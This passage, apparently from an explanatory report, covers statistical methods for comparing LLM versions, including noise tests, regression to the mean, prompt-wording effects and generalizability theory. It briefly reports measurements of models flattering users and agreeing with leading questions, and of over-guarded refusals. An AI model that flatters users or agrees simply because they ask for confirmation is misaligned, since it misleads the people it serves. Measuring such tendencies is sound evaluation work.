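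His other check was a permutation test, which shuffles the version labels many times to estimate how many changes would appear if the versions did not differ. This gave upper limits of 229 changes in each direction for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded its limit. Qwen's 306 improvements also exceeded its limit, but its 254 deteriorations did not.

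This test seems to have little to do with sampling noise. Cacioli shuffled the labels in blocks, apparently swapping all ten runs of a question at once. That could turn a rise from two right answers to nine into a fall from nine to two, but it couldn't alter the number of changed questions. The limits fit this reading. If 560 changed questions got their directions by coin toss, the upper 5% limit for improvements would be about 299, and for 426 questions it would be about 230. Such a test can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that either is more common than noise alone would produce. Qwen's deteriorations fell below the limit because they were the less common direction, which doesn't make them spurious. Llama's 270 passed only because the limit came from the smaller of the two counts.

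Shuffling single runs between the versions would have tested for noise. To do this, the evaluator pools each question's 20 answers, randomly assigns ten to each version, counts how many questions cross the threshold, and repeats this many times. Running the old version another ten times and comparing them with its first ten would test for noise even more directly.

### Regression to the mean

Among the questions that could show change, 163 of those that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time improved, and none deteriorated. Of those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Much of this pattern would appear even if the update had not helped with hard questions or done harm on easy ones, partly because a score near zero has little room to fall. Cacioli had also removed the questions that both versions always got wrong, so a question that Llama 3 never got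 right stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once.

Regression to the mean adds to the pattern. Extreme scores are partly luck, and the luck does not usually repeat. If a version gets a question right half the time, it has a 5.5% chance of getting it right eight or more times in ten runs. When that happens, an evaluator who selects high-scoring questions will include this one, and in the next ten runs the version will get it right about five times.

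Jacobson and Truax give a formula that estimates a true score T from an observed score X by pulling it towards the group's average M:

T = r × X + (1 − r) × M

For their patient, this gives 0.8 × 32.5 + 0.2 × 40, or 34. So the patient's score would be expected to rise by 1.5 of the 15 points without therapy. Someone comparing versions can avoid the problem by using half of the old version's runs to sort the questions by difficulty and the other half to measure the change.

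Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't depend on subject matter, yet Llama's scores fell in physics and Qwen's in law. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because if Llama 3 happened to be unusually good at physics, it had more high scores there that could fall.

### Giving each question its own uncertainty

Cacioli suggests a beta-binomial or hierarchical model as a remedy for the unequal noise. In a beta-binomial model, a question's chance of a right answer starts with a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. After k right answers in n runs, the distribution becomes

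Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean (α + k) / (α + β + n)

so α and β work like imaginary right and wrong answers added to the real ones. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses this calculation separately for each prompt. Suppose that the old version gets a question right 5 times out of 10 and the new one 7 times. With α = β = 1, the estimates are 50% and 67%, and the probability that the new version is really better on this question is 81%. Cacioli's index for the Llama pair would be 0.2/0.085, or 2.4, and would class the question as reliably improved.

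The starting distribution should come from the data. Sida Wang finds that Beta(m, 1 − m), where m is a model's average accuracy, fits many tests well. This distribution implies that half of the variance in single answers is sampling noise. The share is only about 22% in Cacioli's figures for Llama 3, so the distribution would fit his questions badly.

A hierarchical model estimates all the questions together. One simple form is

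log-odds of a right answer from the old version = d(i)

log-odds of a right answer from the new version = d(i) + μ + u(i)

where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)), d(i) is how easy question i is, μ is the average change, and u(i) is how far question i departs from that average. The standard deviation of the u(i) then measures churn with the sampling noise taken out. The model pulls the estimates for noisy questions towards the average, which also counters regression to the mean. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which calls this partial pooling, recommends that evaluators stop running a question once its estimate is precise enough, and that leaves more runs for the middling questions. A bell curve for u(i) would suit Qwen poorly, since most of its questions didn't change and many of the rest reversed completely. A model that lets some share of questions have no change at all would fit better.

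No statistical model can make up for a lack of runs. An evaluator needs about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one question's score from 70% to 50%. Cacioli recommends at least three runs, because three give a reliability of 0.90. That is enough to rank the questions by difficulty, but with three runs, the score of a question at 50% has a standard error of 29 points. Even with correct thresholds, testing 2,000 unchanged questions at the 5% level could produce as many as 100 false alarms.

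### From right answers to trait scores

The same logic works for flattery or caution, with prompts in place of questions and average ratings in place of shares of right answers. The noise then has to be estimated from the spread of ratings across runs, because p(1 − p) applies only to right-or-wrong answers. For the flattery ratings with a standard deviation of 0.8, ten runs of each version give a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/10), or 0.36, for the difference between the two averages, so a prompt's average has to move by about 0.7 points to stand out. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a counterpart to the beta-binomial model for graded answers, with an imaginary count for each possible grade. Someone has to decide which direction is worse before a change in a trait can be classed as a positive or negative flip.

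Scores that combine many items are much steadier than single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice. The two answers were identical in only 70.5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.55. Averaging 35 repeated items for each model raised the correlation to 0.915. But this correlation is measured across 50 different models, and two versions of one model probably differ much less. If a trait score has an error of 0.1, its reliability is 0.96 when true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, but 0.50 when they have a standard deviation of only 0.1 across versions of one model. An evaluator comparing versions should therefore look at the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is 0.1 in both cases, rather than the reliability.

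The error also has to be measured separately for each version. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had models answer a survey 20 times as each of 30 invented people. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across 31 models, and 23 matched or beat a human benchmark of 0.78.

Even a reliable change in a questionnaire score may not reflect a change in behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put 300 items about typical model behaviour, such as refusing too much, to 25 models 30 times each. The trait scores were stable across runs, with correlations of at least 0.965, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' answers was only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it far more guarded. The scores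 also depended on the question format, since direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders.

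## How far do wording, question order and system messages move a model's measured character?

Repeating a prompt averages out random variation but not the effect of the wording, which is the same in every run. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 about the proposition that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. It agreed when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". They used temperature zero, so repeating either question would have given almost the same answer each time.

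### Which changes should leave character alone

Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a version's answers across prompts that ask the same thing, and it counts as measurement error. Using a synonym, adding a space, reordering the questions or switching from lettered to numbered options should not change a model's measured character. Reversing a question, however, should change the answer but not the opinion, so a model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?"

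A system message that assigns a role is meant to change the model's behavior. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) describes Turing tests in which GPT-4.5 tried to pass for a human. Its success rate was higher with a 187-word system message describing a personality and a way of writing than with a 21-word message that only told it to convince people, by 33.4 percentage points in one group of participants and 41.5 in another. Evaluators shouldn't count this difference as error, because the longer message did what it was written to do. An evaluator comparing versions has to keep the role constant or treat each role as a separate test, since two versions that behave alike as plain assistants may play a role differently.

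The position of an instruction also matters. When *Position is Power* (2025) moved the same information about an audience from the user's prompt to the system message, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions became more strongly and consistently biased. But two system messages that both amount to "You are a helpful assistant" should be treated as paraphrases. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) allows for this kind of variation by giving each model every questionnaire item under three default system messages.

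Conversation history should affect a model's answers in some cases but not others. A gentler tone is appropriate if a user has just mentioned a death in the family. If the history contains only earlier items from the same questionnaire, it shouldn't affect the next answer.

### PERSIST: 250 orders and 100 paraphrases

PERSIST is probably the largest test of these effects on personality questionnaires. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues describe it in a 2026 conference paper, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected more than 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion weights. The models rated statements from 1 to 5 on two questionnaires written for people: the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The researchers asked the questions one at a time in a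 single conversation, in 250 random orders. They also tried 100 paraphrases of each question, which a Qwen model wrote and two of the researchers checked.

Most runs used a temperature of zero, so the spread comes mainly from the changes to the prompt. The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs. It fell as models grew, but it stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion weights. (Few models support that last finding. In the experiments on order and paraphrase, only Llama 3.1 405B and perhaps DeepSeek V3 were that large.)

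A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five trait score averages about nine questions, so if their deviations were independent, the trait score would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. It may well be larger, because the answers come from the same conversation. Even 0.1 would make versions harder to compare, since it is as large as the average change in GPT-5.5's trait scores after an invented divorce or promotion. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 250 random orders has a standard error of about 0.02.

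Sampling at temperature zero may also exaggerate the spread, because a paraphrase that lowers a model's chance of agreeing only from 55% to 45% reverses its answer.

Question order mattered only when earlier questions stayed in the conversation, so an evaluator can remove this effect by starting a new conversation for each question. Keeping the history made the 19 models below 50 billion weights more variable and the four larger ones less variable. Paraphrasing the questions as well as reordering them increased the spread further only in those four. The reported p-values for the four are below 0.01, but the researchers' test can't give a value below 0.125 with four pairs. They must have counted questions or something similar as separate observations, so the result is good evidence about these four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

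Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit language models, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were no steadier. System messages that assigned roles moved the traits in the expected directions. For example, a Buddhist monk persona scored lower on the dark traits than the plain assistant. The monk persona's answers also varied less from run to run, while those of a persona with schizophrenia varied more.

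Surprisingly, reasoning before answering often increased variability, including in DeepSeek and Claude models. The researchers suggest that a model finds different justifications in different runs, which lead it to different answers. That is plausible, but they raised the temperature to 0.6 for this comparison, so the extra spread may be partly sampling noise. By contrast, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that reasoning made the results of bias tests vary less across 54 versions of the prompt, particularly when models had to choose directly between two options, though it also made those choices more biased.

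Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their data are too narrow to support this conclusion, because PERSIST measured only how models fill in questionnaires, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Worry about prompt sensitivity grew after 2023, when Sclar and colleagues reported that accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between equivalent prompts. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing.

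Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve prompt templates for each. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, ignoring what it would write. With this method, Google's small Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% of a set of science questions right, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so this is probably an error for 1.7.) The rankings of four open models also became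 more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Scoring needs to recognise the same answer in another form, but it doesn't need a judge to do so. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were as steady as the judge's.

The human grading in the same study is less reassuring than its authors suggest. People graded the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions the answers were all correct or all wrong, so on the other 27% at least one template changed the result. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Average scores can stay steady across wordings while many individual answers change, as they can across versions.

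Some of that change would have happened without any rewording. *BiAxisBias*, a 2026 test of bias, is unusual in measuring how much. It found that 10.5% of 320 cases changed across three wordings, while 6.3% changed across three runs of an identical prompt. The difference of about 4 points is probably real (95% interval 1 to 7.5), but sampling noise could account for more than half of the apparent prompt sensitivity.

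Others have looked inside models, where the scoring of finished answers can't interfere. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare the hidden states, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text at each layer of its processing, for two prompts with the same meaning. For small differences,

|change in log-probability of the right answer| ≤ steepness × distance between hidden states

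where steepness is how fast the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. One might expect a model to bring equivalent prompts closer together as it processes them. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance grew from near 0 to about 70. A high ceiling doesn't prove that the probabilities really differ, so Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. Their models were small, with 4 billion weights at most. They also measured the probability of the right answer as the very next token, which comes close to the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, because a model can lower that probability merely by starting its sentence differently.

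Models differ in how sensitive they are to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models by how much small changes to a template altered the combinations of words that influenced the answer. Models with more weights and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were less sensitive than models that use only some. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. A new version may therefore be less sensitive than the old one, so an evaluator needs to measure prompt sensitivity for both.

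Newer commercial models are also sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful word-level change, such as adding typing errors, lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most harmful paraphrase lowered them by only 0.4 points for Claude but 5.7 for GPT-5. These figures are on the high side because they come from single runs and report only the worst change in each group. Hua and colleagues seem to be right about the largest spreads in the older literature, but a smaller sensitivity remains even with better scoring, and it still matters when two versions are close.

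### When there is no right answer

Character tests can't use the same remedy, because they have no correct answer for a judge to recognise in different words. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the opening question of a political questionnaire in ten ways, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of its 62 propositions. The model's position on the political map moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, but it stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

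Other studies find that rewording changes the size of a tendency more than its direction. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) repeated a bias test on six models with three new wordings, and the bias kept its original direction in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 over three wordings but was always positive. The ranking of models was less stable. In Bangla, one Qwen model was the least biased of three under one wording and the most biased under another, although a change of serving software may have contributed.

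Reversing a question changes a model's measured character more than ordinary rewording does. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) estimates how readily models choose to act. Each of five ordinary rewordings preserved the sign of this tendency in at least 15 of 16 models, but only seven models kept the same sign under all three reversed wordings. Some of the others tended to answer no whatever the question was.

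Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates such habits from opinions. Let p₁ be the probability that a model endorses an action when it has to say "yes" to do so ("Do you approve?"), and p₂ the probability when it has to say "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

opinion = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

Opinion and pull both run from −1 to 1. A model that endorses an action 35% of the time under the first question and 85% under the second has an opinion of +0.20, slightly in favour, and a pull of −0.50, strongly towards "no". Huang put moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, at a temperature of 1. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average pull of −0.91, so its rates of answering "yes" to the two questions added up to 9% on average. Huang varied which option came first and attributed −0.70 of this pull to the word "no" itself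 and −0.21 to its position. Reasoning removed most of the pull, another result that fits poorly with PERSIST.

Balancing the questions doesn't remove every such habit. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no preference for the word "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and alternated their meanings, the model clearly favoured whichever letter affirmed the question, by 0.42.

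### Questionnaires and open conversation

Questionnaire answers may vary differently from conduct in conversation, partly because a questionnaire reduces the whole answer to one word or number, so a preference for "no" or for the first option can decide it. A conversation has no fixed options to prefer. A questionnaire may also force a choice that the model would otherwise avoid. When Röttger and colleagues listed the options without insisting that the model pick one, three of their four GPT versions never gave a usable answer. In a sample of unusable answers from all ten of their models, 63% argued both sides.

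Describing oneself is also a different task from acting. Contreras found almost no link between the two and suggests that fine-tuning teaches models to describe themselves consistently without making their behavior match. Verbosity came closest to an exception. Models' self-descriptions of it had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, but hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes adjusting a model's internal states to shift its personality. The adjustment changed questionnaire answers but seemed to have minimal effect on open-ended writing, judging by an informal reading of some outputs. The situation may have affected the writing more than the adjustment did, since a model replying to an angry customer, for example, has a strong cue to be polite whatever its personality score.

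Short answers can still be informative. Huang also let models state their decisions on the dilemmas in free text and had other models classify them. These decisions correlated at a median of 0.87 with numerical ratings averaged over 24 forms of the question. Contreras's result may differ because Huang's models judged a particular case, while Contreras's described their own habits. Neither study rewords a questionnaire and a conversation to the same degree and compares how much the results change, so it remains unclear whether questionnaire results vary more or just in different ways.

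### When the sign of a version difference depends on the wording

Two model versions with the same opinions can appear to differ because one is more inclined to answer "no", and the direction of the apparent difference depends on the question's wording. In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91, toward "no", while the later Claude Sonnet 5 had one of about +0.1. If the two held exactly the same opinions, the newer version would endorse an action about 50 percentage points more often than the older one when asked "Do you approve?" and about 50 points less often when asked "Do you oppose?" An evaluator who used only one of these questions would report a large change in values that hadn't happened.

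A study of flattery contains a case that doesn't need this assumption. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a puppy. Each model answered a neutral question ("Is Cooper the better choice?") and a request for confirmation ("Cooper is the better choice, right?"). The score is the change in agreement from the first to the second, so a negative score means that the model agrees less when the user asks for confirmation. Parikh also used a second wording, "Should I go with Cooper?" and "I should go with Cooper, right?". For two pairs of Claude versions, the results were:

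| Version | Wording | Agrees, neutral | Agrees, "right?" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Better choice | 84% | 76% | −8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Better choice | 59% | 20% | −39 |
| Sonnet 5 | Go with | 92% | 53% | −39 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Go with | 71% | 55% | −16 |
| Opus 4.5 | Better choice | 16% | 5% | −11 |
| Opus 4.6 | Better choice | 70% | 28% | −42 |
| Opus 4.5 | Go with | 76% | 36% | −40 |
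| Opus 4.6 | Go with | 90% | 72% | −18 |

Sonnet 5.5 resists the request for confirmation much more than Sonnet 5 did under the first wording, but much less under the second. The Opus versions show the same reversal. Each percentage is based on 160 answers, so the change in score between two versions has a standard error of at most about 7 points. All four changes are more than three times that, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them, even allowing for a search of 106 models for reversals. The test used only 20 decisions, and others might give different results.

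The reversal comes from subtracting agreement with the neutral question, which depends on the wording. "Should I go with Cooper?" is not quite a paraphrase of "Is Cooper the better choice?", because a model can approve of Cooper without preferring it to Biscuit, the other name. Agreement with the "right?" question alone doesn't reverse. Between the Sonnet versions, it falls from 76% to 20% under one wording and barely moves under the other. Between the Opus versions, it rises under both wordings.

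The same problem affects claims about whole generations of models. Under the first wording, newer releases within a family tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.50 between release order and score. Under the second, the correlation was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Parikh recommends comparing two requests that differ in a single word, such as "right?" and "maybe?", a method that needs no neutral question. Measured this way, the gap widened from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 and narrowed from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, under both wordings and under a third that named both options.

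An evaluator should therefore test both versions with several wordings and check the difference under each wording before averaging. For the two Sonnet versions, the original score changed by −31, +10 and +23 points under the three wordings. These changes average to less than +1 point, which would look as if nothing had changed.

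## How can variation be divided among version, prompt, system message and chance?

If the change between two versions is −31 points under one wording and +23 under another, an average over three wordings is an unreliable estimate of the average change over all the wordings that users might choose. The more the change varies from wording to wording, the less reliable the estimate is. Generalizability theory is a set of methods for estimating, from one experiment, how much the change varies across wordings, system messages and runs, and then using those estimates to decide which measurements to add.

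The theory comes from educational testing. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan gave it its most extensive treatment in a book of 2001. In a shorter introduction, Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, imagines an investigator who measures how well people write. Prompts and raters are her facets, the conditions of measurement that could have been otherwise. She begins with a G study (generalizability study), in which everyone writes an essay on every prompt and every rater grades every essay. From the scores she estimates these variance components:

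| Source of variance | Component |
|---|---|
| People (some write better) | 0.25 |
| Prompts (some are easier) | 0.06 |
| Raters (some are stricter) | 0.02 |
| Person by prompt (some people do better on some prompts) | 0.15 |
| Person by rater | 0.04 |
| Prompt by rater | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

She then does a decision study (D study), which needs no new data. To predict the error of a planned test, she divides each component by the number of conditions the test averages over. With three prompts and two raters, the error variance for comparing people with each other is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6, or 0.09. More than half of it comes from the person-by-prompt interaction, so an extra prompt would reduce the error more than an extra rater. If she compares people with a fixed pass mark instead, easy prompts and strict raters matter too, and the error variance rises to 0.12.

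### A model of a trait score

In a comparison of versions, the versions take the place of the people. Each trait score is a sum of effects:

score = μ + v + p + s + vp + vs + ps + vps + e

Here μ is the overall average, and v, p and s are the amounts by which a version, a prompt and a system message raise the score on average. The term vp is the version-by-prompt interaction, the extra effect a prompt has on a particular version. The terms vs, ps and vps are the other interactions, and e is the chance deviation of a single run.

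Suppose that versions A and B answer the same prompts under the same system messages. Subtracting A's score from B's in each combination gives

gap = (v_B − v_A) + (vp_B − vp_A) + (vs_B − vs_A) + (vps_B − vps_A) + (e_B − e_A)

The terms p, s and ps have cancelled. If a request for comments on a poem draws half a point of extra flattery from both versions, the gap stays the same. But if it draws 0.5 points from A and 0.9 from B, 0.4 points remain in the gap, and another prompt would have left a different amount. Interactions therefore don't cancel. With P prompts, S system messages and R runs per combination, the average gap has the variance

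2 × [σ²(vp)/P + σ²(vs)/S + σ²(vps)/(PS) + σ²(e)/(PSR)]

and its standard error is the square root of that. The 2 is there because both versions contribute. R appears only in the last term, so more runs reduce nothing else.

This formula treats the versions as fixed because the evaluator wants to know about A and B themselves. It treats the prompts and system messages as random, since the prompts, for example, stand for many others that someone might have typed. A facet can also be treated as fixed when nobody wants to generalise beyond it. A company that always uses the same system message can therefore drop the σ²(vs) term, but its conclusion then applies only to that message.

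### A worked example

Suppose that B scores 0.20 points higher than A for flattery. The version-by-prompt variance is 0.04, the version-by-system-message variance is 0.02, the run variance is 0.25, and the three-way interaction is zero. An evaluator who ran each version 100 times on one prompt, and counted only the run variance, would get a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/100), or 0.071. Including the version-by-prompt and version-by-system-message variances raises it to √(2 × (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.0025)), or 0.354. The table compares this design with two broader ones, using the normal approximation (1.96 standard errors either side) for the intervals.

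| Prompts × system messages × runs | Runs per version | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 100, run noise only | 100 | 0.071 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| 1 × 1 × 100, all sources | 100 | 0.354 | −0.49 to 0.89 |
| 20 × 5 × 1, all sources | 100 | 0.130 | −0.06 to 0.46 |
| 40 × 20 × 1, all sources | 800 | 0.068 | 0.07 to 0.33 |

The first row correctly supports the narrow claim that B flatters more than A on this prompt under this system message, which may be all that a company with one fixed prompt needs. The second row applies the same data to prompts and system messages in general. At that level, the data give almost no evidence about which version flatters more, and B could easily be the less flattering one.

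Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 prompts and 5 system messages cuts the standard error by almost two thirds. The interval still includes zero, so the evaluator can't say which version flatters more. If only those five system messages were of interest, the σ²(vs) term would drop out, the standard error would be 0.095, and the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.39. The evaluator has to decide before seeing the data whether the comparison covers only those five system messages or others too, because the result will tend to influence a decision made later.

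The last design supports the claim that B flatters more on average across prompts and system messages like those tested, but not that it flatters more in every combination of them. The true gap varies between combinations with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.06), or 0.35, so if the average gap is 0.20, B is the less flattering version in about 28% of combinations.

These results hold only if both versions get the same prompts. If some prompts drew more flattery than others from both versions, with a variance of 0.30 across prompts, giving each version its own 20 prompts would raise the standard error of the 20 × 5 design from 0.130 to 0.217.

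In practice the evaluator has to estimate the components. A short way is to fill a table with the gaps, one row per prompt and one column per system message, and do an ordinary two-way analysis of variance. The variance of the average gap is then approximately

(MS_prompts + MS_system messages − MS_residual) / (PS)

MS_prompts is S times the variance of the row averages, MS_system messages is P times the variance of the column averages, and MS_residual is the variance left over after removing row and column effects. With only five columns, the estimate of how much system messages matter is rough, and the multiplier of 1.96 is too small. For the 20 × 5 design it should be about 2.4, which widens the interval to −0.12 to 0.52.

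### What a single condition hides

With only one prompt, no analysis can separate the version effect (v) from the version-by-prompt interaction (vp), because every score from version B contains both. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". Larger samples don't solve it. He describes organisations that declare their essay grading reliable because two raters agreed closely in many separate studies, each with a single prompt. In each study, the person-by-prompt interaction is counted as writing skill, so adding more single-prompt studies with new prompts doesn't correct the reported reliability. A second study with at least two prompts does help, and it can be much smaller than the main one.

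With a single run in each combination, the evaluator also can't tell a three-way interaction from noise, because the terms vps and e occur only as a sum. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons under three kinds of prompt, and their highest-order interaction is merged with noise in this way. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their tests of altered questions. The problem is more severe in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend. It sets out separate components for prompts, models and repeats, but the components it reports come from an analysis with only one random effect, the combination of model and prompt. That analysis can't separate the variance due to the model from the variance due to the prompt.

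One run per combination is enough to estimate the standard error of the gap, because the interaction and noise terms enter it only as a sum. Separating them helps in deciding whether to add more runs. Suppose the 0.25 in the example had come from single runs. If all of it is noise, ten runs per combination instead of one would lower the standard error of the 20 × 5 design from 0.130 to 0.112. If all of it is interaction, the extra runs would not lower the standard error.

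Repeated runs also measure chance only if the model generates a new reply each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked nine judges (language models that score other models' answers) to score each answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service that forwarded the requests had stored the first reply and returned it again. If this had gone unnoticed, the variance between runs would have seemed close to zero.

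The label on a component can also mislead. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in reasoning scores to repeats, but that doesn't make rerunning a test pointless. This component seems to measure whether a whole rerun scored higher or lower than the others, and chance differences between single answers mostly average out over a whole test. Another quarter of the variance remains unexplained after accounting for systems, questions and their interaction, and most of that is probably noise in single answers.

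### A decomposition with 12,000 answers

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each model 100 times on every one. Software rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each answer, which they call fluency. The variance divided up as follows:

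| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Runs | 11% | 34% |

Two measures of the same answers thus have very different sources of variance. Comparing the number of ideas requires many runs, while the prompt is a greater concern when reporting a model's level of originality.

The 36% includes the effect of prompts that were meant to change originality, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording alone. One prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Five of the ten prompts were a plain baseline and four minor variations on it, one reworded, one reordered, one with spelling mistakes and one that banned titles and colons. Based on the published averages, the variance among these five is about a seventh of the variance among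 all ten.

Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt share, which is far too narrow for generalising to other prompts or models. They calculated it by resampling runs while keeping the same ten prompts and 12 models. With only ten prompts, the true variance between prompts could be anywhere from half to more than three times the estimate, assuming prompt effects follow a bell curve.

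### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the same ten prompts

The 12 models included two successive OpenAI releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers published the averages for every model and prompt, which makes it possible to extract the change between these two:

| Prompt | Change in originality | Change in number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.12 | −39 |
| One example given | −0.18 | −15 |
| Think across domains | −0.27 | +80 |
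| Avoid generic ideas | −0.23 | +4 |
| Think step by step | −0.12 | −108 |
| Most creative person | −0.47 | −12 |
| New phrasing | −0.14 | +38 |
| No titles or colons | +0.08 | +17 |
| New order | −0.11 | +51 |
| Spelling mistakes | −0.08 | +30 |

Originality fell by 0.16 points on average. Counting only the noise between runs, the standard error of this average is 0.003, which would leave almost no doubt about the fall. Treating the prompts as random raises the standard error to 0.045, about 16 times as large, and gives a 95% interval of −0.27 to −0.06. That is still good evidence that GPT-5.2's ideas were less original on prompts like these ten.

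The result is weaker for the baseline and its four minor variations, where the average change is −0.07, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.04. So much of the difference between the versions is in how they respond to being pushed to be creative, and an evaluator interested only in plain requests couldn't be sure that the versions differ. The one reversal, a rise of 0.08 under the ban on titles and colons, is about ten times its standard error from run-to-run variation, so it isn't sampling noise.

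The version-by-prompt variance is about 0.010 and the run variance is 0.004. With one run per prompt instead of 100, the standard error would have been about 0.053 rather than 0.045. The other 99 runs therefore added very little precision to this comparison, and ten more prompts would have added much more. By contrast, Sida Wang finds that when models are compared on tests with right and wrong answers, the noise between runs is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

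The average change in the number of ideas is +5, with an interval from −33 to +42, but GPT-5.2 gave 108 fewer ideas when told to think step by step and 80 more when told to think across domains. The number of ideas also varied more between runs of GPT-5.1 than of GPT-5.2, which violates the trait-score model's assumption that runs are equally noisy in both versions. On the baseline prompt, the standard deviation was 132 for GPT-5.1 and 30 for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 varied less on every other prompt too.

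Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings and added no system message of their own. The contrast is therefore between two combinations of weights, settings and serving software, and it doesn't show how system messages would have changed the gap.

### Judges, wording and total evaluation error

Scoring adds more facets. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) proposes a framework called total evaluation error, named after total survey error in opinion research. It adds judges, temperature and the wording of instructions to the usual components. A researcher runs a small pilot that varies all of these, estimates the components, and uses a D study to decide where to spend the rest of the budget. Like the formula above, the framework treats models as fixed and wordings as random.

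Messing divided up the error variance in safety ratings of 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. Three judges rated each answer as safe or unsafe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, their disagreements about particular answers for 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of their instructions for 12.4%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

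Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions, and the answers being judged were already written, so the study can't show how much a model's answers depend on the user's prompt. Messing's shares refer to the variance of the overall average, in which noise between runs has almost disappeared because the design averages over so many runs. Haase and colleagues' shares refer to single answers, so the two sets of shares aren't comparable.

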